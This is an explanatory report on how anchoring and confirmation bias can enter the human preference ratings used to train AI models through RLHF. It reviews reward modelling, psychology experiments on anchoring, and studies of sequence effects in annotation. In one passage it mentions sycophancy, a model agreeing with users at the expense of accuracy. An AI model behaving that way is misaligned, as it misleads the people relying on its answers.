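# Anchoring and confirmation bias in the human ratings used to train AI systems

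## How do human ratings train an AI system, and what are anchoring and confirmation bias?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. Developers then pay people to mark which of a model's answers are better, and adjust the model to give more answers like those. These people are raters, though many papers call them annotators or labelers.

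Raters are prone to two common human biases that psychologists have studied for decades. Anchoring occurs when a person's judgement shifts toward a value or label they saw beforehand, by more than the information it gives about the item justifies. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes, more than that belief justifies. If many raters are biased in the same direction, the bias ends up in the training data and can then affect the model.

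### From a prompt to a trained model

Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for what it does, which works well when somebody can write down what deserves a reward. That is easy for a board game, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer to a question about cooking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as a way around this problem, because people define the goal through their feedback and the designer does not have to specify it ahead of time. The survey traces the modern form to work from 2011 on learning from pairwise preferences. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the intuition that RLHF works because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than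 writing a good one.

Suppose a developer has a model answer the prompt "Is it safe to reheat rice?" twice. Answer A is yes, provided you cooled the rice quickly, kept it in the fridge and heat it until it steams. Answer B is no, throw leftover rice away. A rater reads both and marks a preference, often on a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers usually reduce the mark to a win for A or for B before training on it, which discards most of the detail.

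The prompt, the two answers and the winner make a preference pair. As Lambert points out, the winner only has to beat the other answer, and a pair can be useful even when both answers are wrong. Some developers instead collect a separate score for each answer, for example from 1 to 5, and build pairs by matching a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.

Lambert puts the cost of this work at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries from an outside vendor, with the early weeks spent largely on calibration. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) compare RLHF to survey research and find that it falls short of that field's standards for defining the population of raters and aggregating their answers. The ratings also don't simply reflect the raters' own tastes, because developers tell raters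 in advance what counts as good, then filter out or collapse their disagreements.

Developers use the preference pairs to train a reward model, usually another language model, that outputs a single number predicting how highly people would rate an answer. During reinforcement learning, the main model answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm changes the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the human raters during this step and scores many answers that none of them will read. Developers may then collect new pairs on the updated model's answers and repeat the process. Meta's Llama 2 team did so in 14 stages, by Lambert's count.

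### The formula that turns choices into rewards

Fitting a reward model takes a rule that connects two reward values to a rater's choice. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Suppose A, the answer that says it is safe if you chill it, has a reward of 2, and B, the answer that says to throw it away, has a reward of 1. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or 0.73. The model therefore predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will choose A. It predicts 50 if the rewards are equal and 95 if the gap is 3. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it.

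Developers start from a poor guess at the rewards and improve it pair by pair. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a paper on teaching ethics to driverless cars, describes the usual method, which is to minimise the cross-entropy. For a single pair, this penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A in the example, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is 1.31, and the fitting procedure narrows the gap between the two rewards. Preference probabilities can also be used to simulate a rater. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) took a reward model trained on real human feedback, computed the preference probability for each new pair and drew the simulated rater's choice at random according to that probability.

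The formula includes only the two answers. A rater's fatigue, a number on the screen or an existing dislike of the subject can change the choice, and the fitting procedure treats that change as a difference in quality. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) propose treating feedback as dependent on a "feedback state", which covers the person's knowledge and exhaustion, the information the interface offers and the condition of the model in training. They say current RLHF methods often fail to model this context.

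### How much human rating is left in 2026

Human preference is now one of several sources of reward. Where a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers reward correct answers directly. For open-ended tasks, many developers now write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, and have a language model instead of a human rate each answer against them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two older methods. Reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need a checkable outcome. Rubrics fill part of the gap, but they depend strongly on the quality of the rater, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), and AI raters have biases of their own.

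AI laboratories vary in how much they disclose about their training methods. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has publicly gone furthest in replacing the conventional reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company dropped it altogether. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek uses rubrics and has the model itself act as the judge, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the training of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though the developers often document them only in part.

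Anthropic still uses human preferences. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report released with the model in July, mentions crowd workers who help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic also trains toward a written statement of values, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe in *Claude's Constitution* as playing a crucial role in training. The training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may also include user feedback, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026).

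Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the data used in the later stages of training. Human raters also judge finished models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores from Arena, a public site where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

OpenAI discloses the least on this point. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning for reasoning but doesn't mention raters. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions and data created by vendors and experienced professionals, but doesn't mention preference ratings. These omissions don't show that OpenAI has stopped using them. Lambert concludes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.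 Human ratings could still matter even if their share has shrunk. If a few thousand human judgements set the standard for an AI rater that marks everything else, a bias in those judgements could affect many of the AI's ratings.

### What counts as anchoring or confirmation bias

A rater scoring answers for helpfulness from 1 to 7 might give an answer a 4 on her own, but a 5 after the software shows her that a colleague gave it a 6. Some of that shift may be reasonable, because the colleague could have noticed something she missed. Anchoring is any shift beyond what the colleague's score justifies. It is easiest to isolate when the number she sees carries no information. For example, if the software sets a slider to a random starting position and her scores shift toward it, the whole shift is anchoring.

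The rice example can also show confirmation bias. A rater who grew up hearing that reheated rice is poisonous checks answer A's claims one by one and finds a vague phrase to hold against it. He then picks answer B without checking its claims, because it sounds right to him. Had he given both answers the same scrutiny, he might have picked A. Raters can reasonably draw on prior knowledge, and a pharmacist ought to be suspicious of an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. The bias begins when a belief influences the rating more than the evidence for that belief justifies. Both anchoring and confirmation bias are therefore defined as influence beyond what is justified. This makes them hard to measure, because an observer has to know how far the hint or the belief should have moved the rater before calling the rest a bias.

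Several other problems can look similar in a spreadsheet of ratings. Random error, such as a misclick or a lapse in concentration, is as likely to favour one answer as the other. Position bias is a tendency to favour the first or second answer shown, whatever it contains. Swapping the answers exposes position bias because the rater still prefers the same position, whereas the rice sceptic would still prefer the same answer.

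Automation bias, trusting a machine's output too readily, is harder to distinguish from anchoring. The two overlap in pre-annotation, where software suggests a label and the rater accepts or corrects it. An experiment could help separate them by telling some raters that the suggestion came from an expert system and others that it came from a dice roll. Misplaced trust in machines should disappear in the dice group, so if those raters' labels still shift toward the suggestion, the cause is probably anchoring. Ordinary rating data contain no such comparison, so an analyst who sees raters accept too many bad suggestions usually can't tell which bias is responsible.

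### Where they can enter a rater's work

A rater's day offers at least six openings. The situations below are illustrations of how each could work.

- The preceding item. After a run of dreadful answers scored 1 or 2, a mediocre one may get a low score because the rater stays near the recent numbers (assimilation), or a high one because it shines by comparison (contrast). Only assimilation is anchoring in the sense used here.
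- Another rater's score. Someone who reviews a colleague's work often sees the colleague's verdict before forming one.
- A suggested label. Pre-annotation saves time because the rater starts from the machine's answer, and the same starting point can act as an anchor.
- The rater's own earlier judgement. When raters judge every turn of a conversation, Lambert explains, the conversation traditionally continues from the answer they chose. By the fourth turn a rater is looking at a dialogue that her own choices built, and has some reason to find it good. An earlier score can also serve as an anchor for the next one.
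- A belief about the topic, as with the rice. Confirmation bias has an easier time here if the rater also wrote the prompt and put the belief into it. Lambert passes on a question from the AI researcher John Schulman about whether the same person should do both jobs. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.
- A belief about the model. A rater who thinks answer B comes from the newer system may forgive its errors as slips. Hiding the names helps, though regular users may recognise a model's style. Even speed can set off an expectation: Lambert observes that people may think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast.

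How often any of this happens in commercial RLHF is a separate question. Lambert's list of known problems in preference data includes a preference for long answers, formatting habits, sycophancy and prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the rater's judgment too much. He doesn't name anchoring or confirmation bias in that list. He also says that the effect of subtle interface changes on users is not well studied, which applies to several of the ways described above that bias could enter the ratings.

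### Why more ratings remove some errors and keep others

We can model a rater's score as q + b + e, where q is the score the answer deserves, b is an error that all the raters share, and e is an error specific to this rater on this occasion. If the individual errors are independent and centred on zero, some push scores up and others push them down, so they tend to cancel as more scores are averaged. The individual error left in an average of n ratings has a typical size of σ/√n, where σ is the typical size for one rating. If σ is one point on the scale, averaging the scores of 25 raters reduces this error to 0.2 points, and 100 raters reduce it to 0.1.

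The shared part b, called systematic error, doesn't shrink as more ratings are averaged. If every rater saw the same inflated score first and rated half a point too high as a result, the average of ten thousand ratings would also be half a point too high, though it would look very precise.

Partly shared errors are probably more realistic, and they are nearly as hard to average away. If any two raters' errors correlate at just 0.1, and each rater's error has variance σ², the variance of the average error across n raters is σ² × (0.1 + 0.9/n). This never drops below a tenth of σ², the variance that ten independent raters would give, however many raters are added.

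Choices between two answers behave a little differently. If each rater in the earlier example, where 73 in 100 prefer A, hits the wrong button one time in ten, the share for A falls to 68%, and the gap in reward inferred with the Bradley–Terry formula shrinks from 1 to about 0.78. A still wins, and does so reliably with enough ratings. Suppose instead that 55 in 100 raters would choose A on the merits, but all of them see a suggested label favouring B. If the label sways 11 of those 55, B wins by 56 to 44, and asking more people under the same conditions makes this wrong result more certain.

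Whether a given bias behaves like b or like e depends on how the developer organises the work. If each rater sees the items in a fresh random order, the pull of the preceding item will raise a particular answer's score for some raters and lower it for others, so much of it will cancel. It won't cancel if everyone rates the same list in the same order. Biases from raters' beliefs can also cancel. If raters split evenly over whether reheated rice is poisonous, equally strong biases on the two sides roughly offset each other in the total, though every individual judgement may be unfair. But if nine out of ten raters think it is poisonous, answer A loses, and the reward model is trained on that result just as it would be if A were the worse answer.

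## What have psychology experiments established about anchoring?

Psychologists have studied anchoring for about fifty years, mostly by asking students and online volunteers to estimate facts such as the height of a mountain. The experiments below show how anchors affect human judgement in general. None of the participants were rating AI answers, so the experiments don't establish how much these effects carry over to a rater's work.

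### The wheel of fortune and its replications

In a classic experiment from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100, the anchor. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the anchor, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. The 20-point difference between the estimates was about 36% of the 55-point difference between the anchors. The wheel gave no information about the true percentage, so the whole difference between the estimates counts as anchoring.

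The effect has held up well in large replications. *Many Labs Replication Project* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated four anchoring questions from a 1995 study with 6,344 people in 36 samples. It measured the effect as d, the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The original study had found a d of 0.93. The replications found 1.17 for the distance from San Francisco to New York, 1.79 for the population of Chicago, 2.23 for the height of Mount Everest and 2.42 for the number of babies born each day in the United States. Each effect was statistically significant in every sample.

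Those effects are very large for psychology, but they may partly reflect sensible behaviour. The original participants compared the quantity with the anchor before estimating it. Klein and colleagues skipped the comparison and supplied the anchor as information, and someone who reads a number in a question can reasonably take it as a hint. The anchors were also far too high or far too low, which tends to make the effect larger.

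*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 published and unpublished effects, gives a better estimate of the typical size. The average effect size is 0.825, and it stays large after corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If answers follow a bell curve, this means a random person from the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than a random person from the low-anchor group about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no anchoring. The results vary widely, though, and about 94% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies. The effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is random, concerns a different dimension from the estimate, or merely happens to be nearby.

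That last kind, incidental anchoring, has done badly in replications. The original claim was that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, even though nobody asks them to think about the number. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors* lists two replication attempts, both of which failed. In one, the follow-up project Many Labs 2 tested whether a number in the surroundings changes people's sales estimates, and found an effect of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.30 in the original study. In the other, *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, Shanks and colleagues (2020) ran three studies and found no significant incidental anchoring, but robust anchoring with the standard comparison question. They suggest that people have to think explicitly about a number before it anchors them. If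 so, an item number in the corner of a rater's screen is probably harmless, and a suggested score that the rater has to accept or reject is more of a worry.

Anchoring effects are also weaker when people say how much they would pay for something. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 such studies and found a moderate effect. Early experiments on prices found strong effects that later ones often failed to match.

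### Three explanations of the effect

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. Suppose someone estimating the length of a river would find anything between 2,000 and 4,000 km plausible. If she starts from an anchor of 5,000 km, she tries 4,500, then 4,000, and stops there because it is the first figure that seems possible. If she starts from 500 km, she works upward and stops at 2,000. In both cases she ends up at the edge of her plausible range nearest the anchor.

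Tversky and Kahneman used a multiplication problem to support the idea that people estimate by adjusting from an anchor, but don't adjust far enough. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate either 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8 or the same product written from 8 down to 1. Students who complete only the first few steps have a smaller number to build on when the sequence starts with 1. The median estimate was 512 for the ascending sequence and 2,250 for the descending one, while the correct answer is 40,320. A 2020 experiment by Frech and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Participants in a price negotiation recorded each step of their adjustment, and they moved in one direction from the anchor, in steps that got smaller.

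If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too early, hurrying them should make it worse. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They found no effect of time pressure on anchoring. In the study about river lengths, half of the 180 participants had two minutes to answer 30 questions. Anchoring was very strong, with estimates about 1,570 km longer after high anchors than after low ones, but it was about as strong in both groups. People with the time limit answered faster but reported feeling no more hurried than the others, so the limit may have put less pressure on them than the researchers intended.

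Anchoring largely disappeared in two of the four studies, where people didn't answer by typing in a number as usual. In one, they answered on a visual scale. In the other, they looked at a grid of letters and chose whether it had more b's or more d's. The second result may be relevant to preference pairs, where raters also choose between two options, although judging a grid of letters is very different from judging an essay.

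The German psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, called selective accessibility. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person considers whether it could be 3,000 miles long and thinks of the distance from the north of the United States to the south. If the anchor is 200 miles, she may think only of the state of Louisiana. These thoughts are still fresh in her mind when she gives her own estimate, and they support an estimate near the anchor. This is close to confirmation bias, since the person tests a hypothesis by looking for facts that fit it.

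Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, tested the theory that comparing something with an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with that anchor, which then influence the estimate. If so, the effect should be weaker when the comparison and the estimate concern different dimensions. They asked students whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin is taller or shorter than 150 metres, or than 25 metres, and then asked for either its height or its width. Other students got similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. When both questions concerned the same dimension, the high and low anchors produced answers 1.75 standard deviations apart. When the dimension changed, the gap shrank to 0.24. Students had seen the anchor just as recently in both cases, so the number alone can't explain the difference. But each group had only eight people, and later tests have contradicted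 the theory. Röseler and colleagues consider it falsified.

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argue that anchoring distorts how people use the response scale. After someone has estimated the weight of a raccoon, 1,000 pounds seems like a lot. If she then estimates the weight of a giraffe, she gives a smaller number because it now seems enough to express "very heavy", though her idea of the giraffe hasn't changed. Frederick and Mochon found that estimating a raccoon first shifted people's estimates for a giraffe, but estimating a tricycle first didn't. An anchor on a different scale usually has no effect either. Of the theories of anchoring, theirs fits a rater's situation most closely, because a rater uses the same scale for item after item.

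If anchors work by shifting the scale, a new number on the same scale should override the old one. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, had 512 people compare 13 objects with 13 random numbers of metres that they generated on a sort of slot machine. They estimated the objects' sizes only after all 13 comparisons, so twelve other questions about metres came between each anchor and its estimate. Going from the lowest possible anchor to the highest still raised an estimate by about 234 metres, or 23% of the distance between the anchors. The corresponding coefficient for the person's answer to the preceding question was only about 35, and Bahník is unsure whether that effect would generalise to other objects. Scale distortion may therefore explain the small influence of one answer on the next, but it can't be the main cause of ordinary anchoring.

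No theory of anchoring has been firmly established. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, varied many features of the task at once. Anchoring was stronger when people had to keep something else in mind and when the anchor was more extreme. The overall pattern fitted adjustment, or accounts based on noise in people's judgements, better than it fitted selective accessibility. The result for mental load is hard to reconcile with the null result for time pressure, since both should cut an adjustment short. Röseler and colleagues still think some other version of the adjustment theory is the most promising.

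### What expertise, payment and warnings do

Experts anchor too. In 1987 Northcraft and Neale showed groups of estate agents different listing prices for the same house ($65,900, $71,900, $77,900 or $83,900) and asked them to value it. The real listing price was $74,900. The agents' valuations shifted toward the price they were shown. Strack and Mussweiler cite this study against the adjustment theory, because all four prices were plausible and an agent had no obvious reason to adjust away from any of them. The study is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears, because a listing price is normally informative about a house's value and the agents didn't know that the researchers had made theirs up. That defence is harder to make for the judges studied by Englich and colleagues, since the numbers that influenced their legal decisions were random or uninformative.

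Knowledge seems to reduce anchoring. People in the metastudy who said they knew more about a topic anchored less on it. The researchers measured that knowledge and didn't assign it, so something else about those people could explain the result, but it fits most of the theories. Strack and Mussweiler point out that someone who knows her own age will report it correctly whatever number you mention first. By that reasoning, a rater who can check an answer against a known fact should be fairly safe from anchoring, while one who scores "helpfulness" from 1 to 7 has much less to check against.

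The evidence on whether paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring is mixed and mostly discouraging. Tversky and Kahneman found that payment didn't reduce the effect. Li and colleagues found no discernible difference between price studies with and without financial incentives. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates incentives with smaller effects, but *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same meta-analysis, also reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which incentives did not reduce the effect. The experiment is better evidence because the studies compared in the meta-analysis differ in many other ways. A bonus for accuracy probably won't do much for a rater who doesn't know that the suggested score influenced her.

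Merely warning people that the number is meaningless has also worked poorly. Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched the wheel spin, and Strack and Mussweiler told theirs that the values had been chosen at random, but both groups still anchored on the numbers. Wilson and colleagues (1996) found that people had difficulty avoiding the effect even when forewarned. Some of the evidence in that paper comes from a fragile form of anchoring, in which people only copy out or look at numbers, so it deserves less weight than the rest. More active debiasing methods did reduce anchoring in the metastudy, and a later section covers the ones that raters could use.

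### Judgements made one after another

In most of these experiments, the researchers give people an anchor, but a rater working through a queue also produces her own, because each rating can influence the next. Psychologists and economists have found this effect in sports judging, courts and banks, with judgements sometimes moving toward the previous one and sometimes away from it.

Damisch and colleagues found that Olympic gymnasts' scores moved toward the previous gymnast's score, an effect called assimilation. The Conversation's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence* says assimilation appears to be the default, and mentions similar findings for prices, students' essays and physical attractiveness. But *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, which analyses the 2012 and 2016 Games, found a contrast effect, with divers scoring higher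 after a poor performance and lower after a good one.

The usual explanation is that the direction of the effect depends on what the judge notices. If two performances seem alike, the judge notices what they share, and the second score moves toward the first. If the differences stand out, the judge uses the first performance as a standard of comparison, and the second score moves away from it. Strack and Mussweiler produced the same reversal in the laboratory. After a question with a high anchor for the winter temperature in the Antarctic, people gave higher estimates for the Antarctic and lower ones for Hawaii. This explanation is plausible, but it is easier to fit to known results than to use to predict new ones. It isn't obvious why two pairs of divers should seem less alike than two gymnasts.

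The order of performers also complicates sports data. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) note in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* that gymnastics coaches often send out their performers from weakest to strongest. Neighbouring gymnasts then deserve similar scores, so a simple correlation between one score and the next will look like assimilation even if the judges are perfect. This can't explain the contrast in diving, since an order based on talent would push neighbouring scores together. Coaches save their best gymnasts for last because judges avoid extreme scores early in a series, when they don't yet know how good or bad the later performances will be, so a brilliant routine earns a higher score at the end. The same pattern appears in figure skating and the Eurovision Song Contest.

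Yes-or-no decisions are also subject to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other outcome due, such as expecting tails because a coin has landed heads three times. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied judges ruling on asylum claims, loan officers reviewing applications and baseball umpires calling pitches. In all three settings, a decision in one direction made the same decision less likely in the next case, for reasons unrelated to the merits. PBS's *How gambler's fallacy affects your decision making* describes the bias as slight.

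Contrast would produce much the same pattern, because an asylum claim looks weaker after a very strong one, whether or not the judge thinks a refusal is due. But contrast depends on how strong the previous case was, while the gambler's fallacy depends on which way the decision went and how long the run had lasted. Chen and colleagues found a stronger effect after longer streaks, which favours the gambler's fallacy, but they say they can't completely rule out contrast. The effect was also stronger among less experienced decision-makers, when successive cases were similar or close in time, and when incentives for accuracy were weak. So paying people for accuracy may reduce this bias more than it reduces ordinary anchoring.

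The expected direction of a rater's bias depends on the task. When she scores answers on a numerical scale, assimilation is more likely if the answers are similar and contrast is more likely if they are very different. A rater who has picked answer A six times in a row may start to feel that B is due, especially if she assumes that the developer mixed the order fairly.

### When using an anchor is reasonable

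Tversky and Kahneman described mental shortcuts such as anchoring as "highly economical and usually effective", but added that they lead to predictable errors. Later researchers have built on the idea that these shortcuts are economical, arguing that some anchoring is the best a person can do with limited time.

Suppose an anchor is 16 points away from the estimate a person would reach with unlimited thought, and each step of thinking halves the remaining distance. The first step removes 8 points of error, the next 4, then 2, then 1. If a step is worth her effort only when it removes more than 1.5 points, she should stop after three steps, with her answer still 2 points off toward the anchor. If her time is more valuable and a step must remove more than 3 points to be worthwhile, she should stop after two, with her answer 4 points off. An outside observer would see anchoring in both cases,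 even though she made the best tradeoff between effort and accuracy.

The argument predicts that people rely on anchors more when their time is more valuable. Lieder and colleagues reported this effect in 2018, but Röseler and colleagues object that the task was so unlike the usual ones that it is hard to say whether the effect was anchoring. They also found no effect of time pressure, which counts against the prediction. Even if the argument is right and a rater paid by the item may be rational to stay near a suggested score, the score is still biased.

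The other defence is that many anchors are informative. Take the rater from the previous section who would have given an answer a 4, saw a colleague's 6 and gave it a 5. If both make independent errors that centre on zero, the most accurate combination weights the colleague's score by

w = σ²_own / (σ²_own + σ²_colleague)

where σ² is the variance of each person's errors. If the two are equally reliable, w is one half and the best score is 5. The rater has done exactly what she should, and there is no anchoring to explain. If the colleague's errors have three times the variance of hers, w is one quarter and the best score is 4.5. Half of her one-point shift was then justified and the other half was bias.

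People take some account of how informative an anchor is. The metastudy found less anchoring on less informative numbers, and Li and colleagues found larger effects for anchors that weren't random. But people don't fully discount uninformative anchors. The numbers from the wheel of fortune and Bahník's slot machine should have had no weight, and participants gave them weights of roughly a third and a quarter, respectively.

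People can also misjudge which cues are informative. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, paid 246 people to take part in an experiment that rewarded accuracy. In the rating conditions, participants saw a band on a slider, knew that it contained an item's true quality, and had to place a rating as close to that quality as they could. The best choice was always the middle of the band. Some saw a suggested rating at the top of the slider, some saw one at the bottom, and some saw their five-person group's average rating from the previous round. The high suggestion raised ratings and the low one had no effect, an asymmetry that Thorsteinson and colleagues had also found in ratings of job performance. The group average raised ratings too, although it was uninformative because the experimenters drew each round's band independently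 of the last. Participants trusted it more than the other suggestions, and that trust accounted for the anchoring.

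## Do raters anchor on earlier items, other people's scores and suggested labels?

What raters have just seen affects their judgements, by amounts ranging from barely measurable to very large. The previous item in a queue has a small effect on the next score, and in some tasks it pushes the next answer in the opposite direction. Labels suggested by software have a much bigger effect. Participants in the studies below did annotation or similar work, such as scoring translations, voting on comments or correcting a machine's labels. Many were crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks online. None was producing preference data for a commercial model.

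### The preceding item

Researchers who build translation software often pay crowdworkers to score its output. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, checked whether such scores depend on the previous item the rater saw. In the largest dataset they analysed, raters compared a machine translation of a news sentence with a reference translation and used a 100-point slider to rate how much of the meaning the machine translation preserved. At least 15 people rated each batch of 100 translations, all in the same order.

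Mathur and colleagues predicted each score from the translation's quality and the rater's previous score, using a kind of regression whose pitfalls a later section covers. They found assimilation in both good raters and raters whose work they had rejected as clearly bad, with coefficients on the previous score of 0.030 and 0.192. If a good rater's previous score was one standard deviation higher, her current score was 0.030 standard deviations higher than the translation's quality would predict. If her scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 0.6 points. The equivalent effect for a bad rater is nearly 4 points.

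The rejected raters may have relied on their previous score because they barely read the translations and had little else to go on. If so, ordinary quality filters already remove much of this bias. The bias also faded as the good raters got used to the task, from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third. It did not fade among the rejected raters.

Two yes/no tasks gave the opposite result. In one, raters judged whether a second sentence followed from the first. In the other, they judged which of two events had happened earlier. Among raters who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, giving one answer made the same answer less likely on the next item, with log-odds coefficients of −0.169 and −0.567. If a rater would otherwise say yes to half the items, a yes on the previous item lowers her chance of saying yes to about 46% in the first task and 36% in the second.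 The second drop appears only when the analysis excludes workers who gave every item the same label. With them included, the coefficient is positive and not significant.

Mathur and colleagues can't tell whether this is the gambler's fallacy or contrast. As the psychology experiments would lead us to expect, the direction of the bias seems to depend on the task. In a fourth dataset, where raters scored headlines for emotions, reliable raters showed no significant effect in either direction. Six other ratings came between one anger score and the next, which may have been enough to remove the effect.

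### Why averaging doesn't remove it

Mathur and colleagues then looked at whether more raters would solve the problem. They grouped the translations by whether the preceding one had scored low, middling or high. With one rater, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. The gap fell to 0.14 with the average of 5 raters, 0.13 with 10 and 0.12 with 15. If the error had been independent between raters, averaging 15 of them would have reduced it to about 0.05, by the σ/√n formula from the first section.

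The gap persists because all the raters saw the translations in the same order. Suppose translation 39 is dreadful and translation 40 is decent. All fifteen raters reach number 40 just after giving a very low score, so most of them score it a little too low, which makes their average too low. If each rater had seen a separate random order, much of this error would have cancelled out, as the first section explained, but the fixed order makes it systematic.

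The gap shrank somewhat, probably because part of it is specific to the individual rater. A rater who is tired and harsh on item 39 is likely to be harsh on item 40 too, and the other raters don't share her mood.

Neither figure is a precise estimate of the effect. The 0.12 doesn't account for the quality of the translations, and among roughly 1,200 items in fixed positions, some good translations will have followed other good ones by chance, which would raise the figure. The 0.030 is probably too low, because the researchers measured a translation's quality by the average score from raters who had all seen the same order, and that average already contains the shared bias.

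Mathur and colleagues don't expect this bias to change the ranking of whole translation systems, because each system's output appears at random places in the batches and the errors even out over many sentences. They worry more about the scores of individual translations, which stay biased and which developers use to train automatic metrics. Reward models also learn from judgements of individual answers, so the same concern applies to them. Anyone who controls the order could also exploit the bias to lower a rival system's score, by always placing its output after a bad translation.

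### The opening items of a batch

The first few items could matter more than any later one, because they give the rater her first idea of what a low or a high score looks like. *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) reports 17 experiments that tested this with 1,640 raters. The raters read customer reviews one at a time, scored how positive each reviewer was from 1 to 5, and could not go back. The researchers treated the average score from a separate group of at least 123 raters, each of whom saw the reviews in a random order, as a review's true score.

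The first set of tests used only food reviews. Some groups began with the two most negative reviews out of 20, some with the three most positive, and some with three chosen at random. Raters gave lower scores overall after starting with positive reviews and higher scores after starting with negative ones. Toker and colleagues call this anchoring, but in the terms used here it is contrast, because the scores moved away from the opening reviews.

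The difference may also come from how the averages were calculated. It is unclear from the paper whether the overall averages include the opening reviews. If they don't, the averages for the groups that began with the three most positive reviews cover a less positive set, and would have been lower even if no rater was biased. The raters' error also differed significantly between openings, but that comparison has the same weakness.

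The later experiments are better controlled. Every group in a comparison rated the same 15 reviews, and the groups differed only in what they rated beforehand. One group rated nothing beforehand, one rated three random reviews, and one rated a "calibration set" of three reviews that the researchers had picked to reduce later errors.

To choose the first three reviews, Toker and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from them whether a rater's later error would be high or low. It was right 61% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. They drew five rules from the model. Under the first two, the opening review should be neither extremely negative nor extremely positive. Under the other three, the second review should be extremely negative, the third should have a true score of about 3, and the second and third should both be reviews that people score consistently.

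The table gives the average error on the reviews that followed, in points on the five-point scale.

| Reviews | No calibration | Three random reviews | Three chosen reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, first set | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Food, second set | 0.44 | not tested | 0.34 |
| Hotels | 0.21 | not tested | 0.16 |

The chosen reviews cut the error by 19%, 23% and 24%. The hotel result is the most impressive because rules drawn from food reviews also worked on hotel reviews. Most of the benefit came early. In the first food set, the error on the first five reviews fell from 0.61 to 0.46, which raters without calibration reached only near the end of the batch.

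These percentages slightly overstate the method's benefit. Raters had to give whole numbers, so a review with a true score of 3.4 produces an error of at least 0.4. The figures in the table appear to leave out this unavoidable error, which averages 0.19 to 0.25 points. With it included, the total error fell by roughly 11% to 15%. The researchers also kept adding raters to some groups until the differences reached statistical significance, which makes the p-values too low. Three positive results in a row reduce this concern somewhat.

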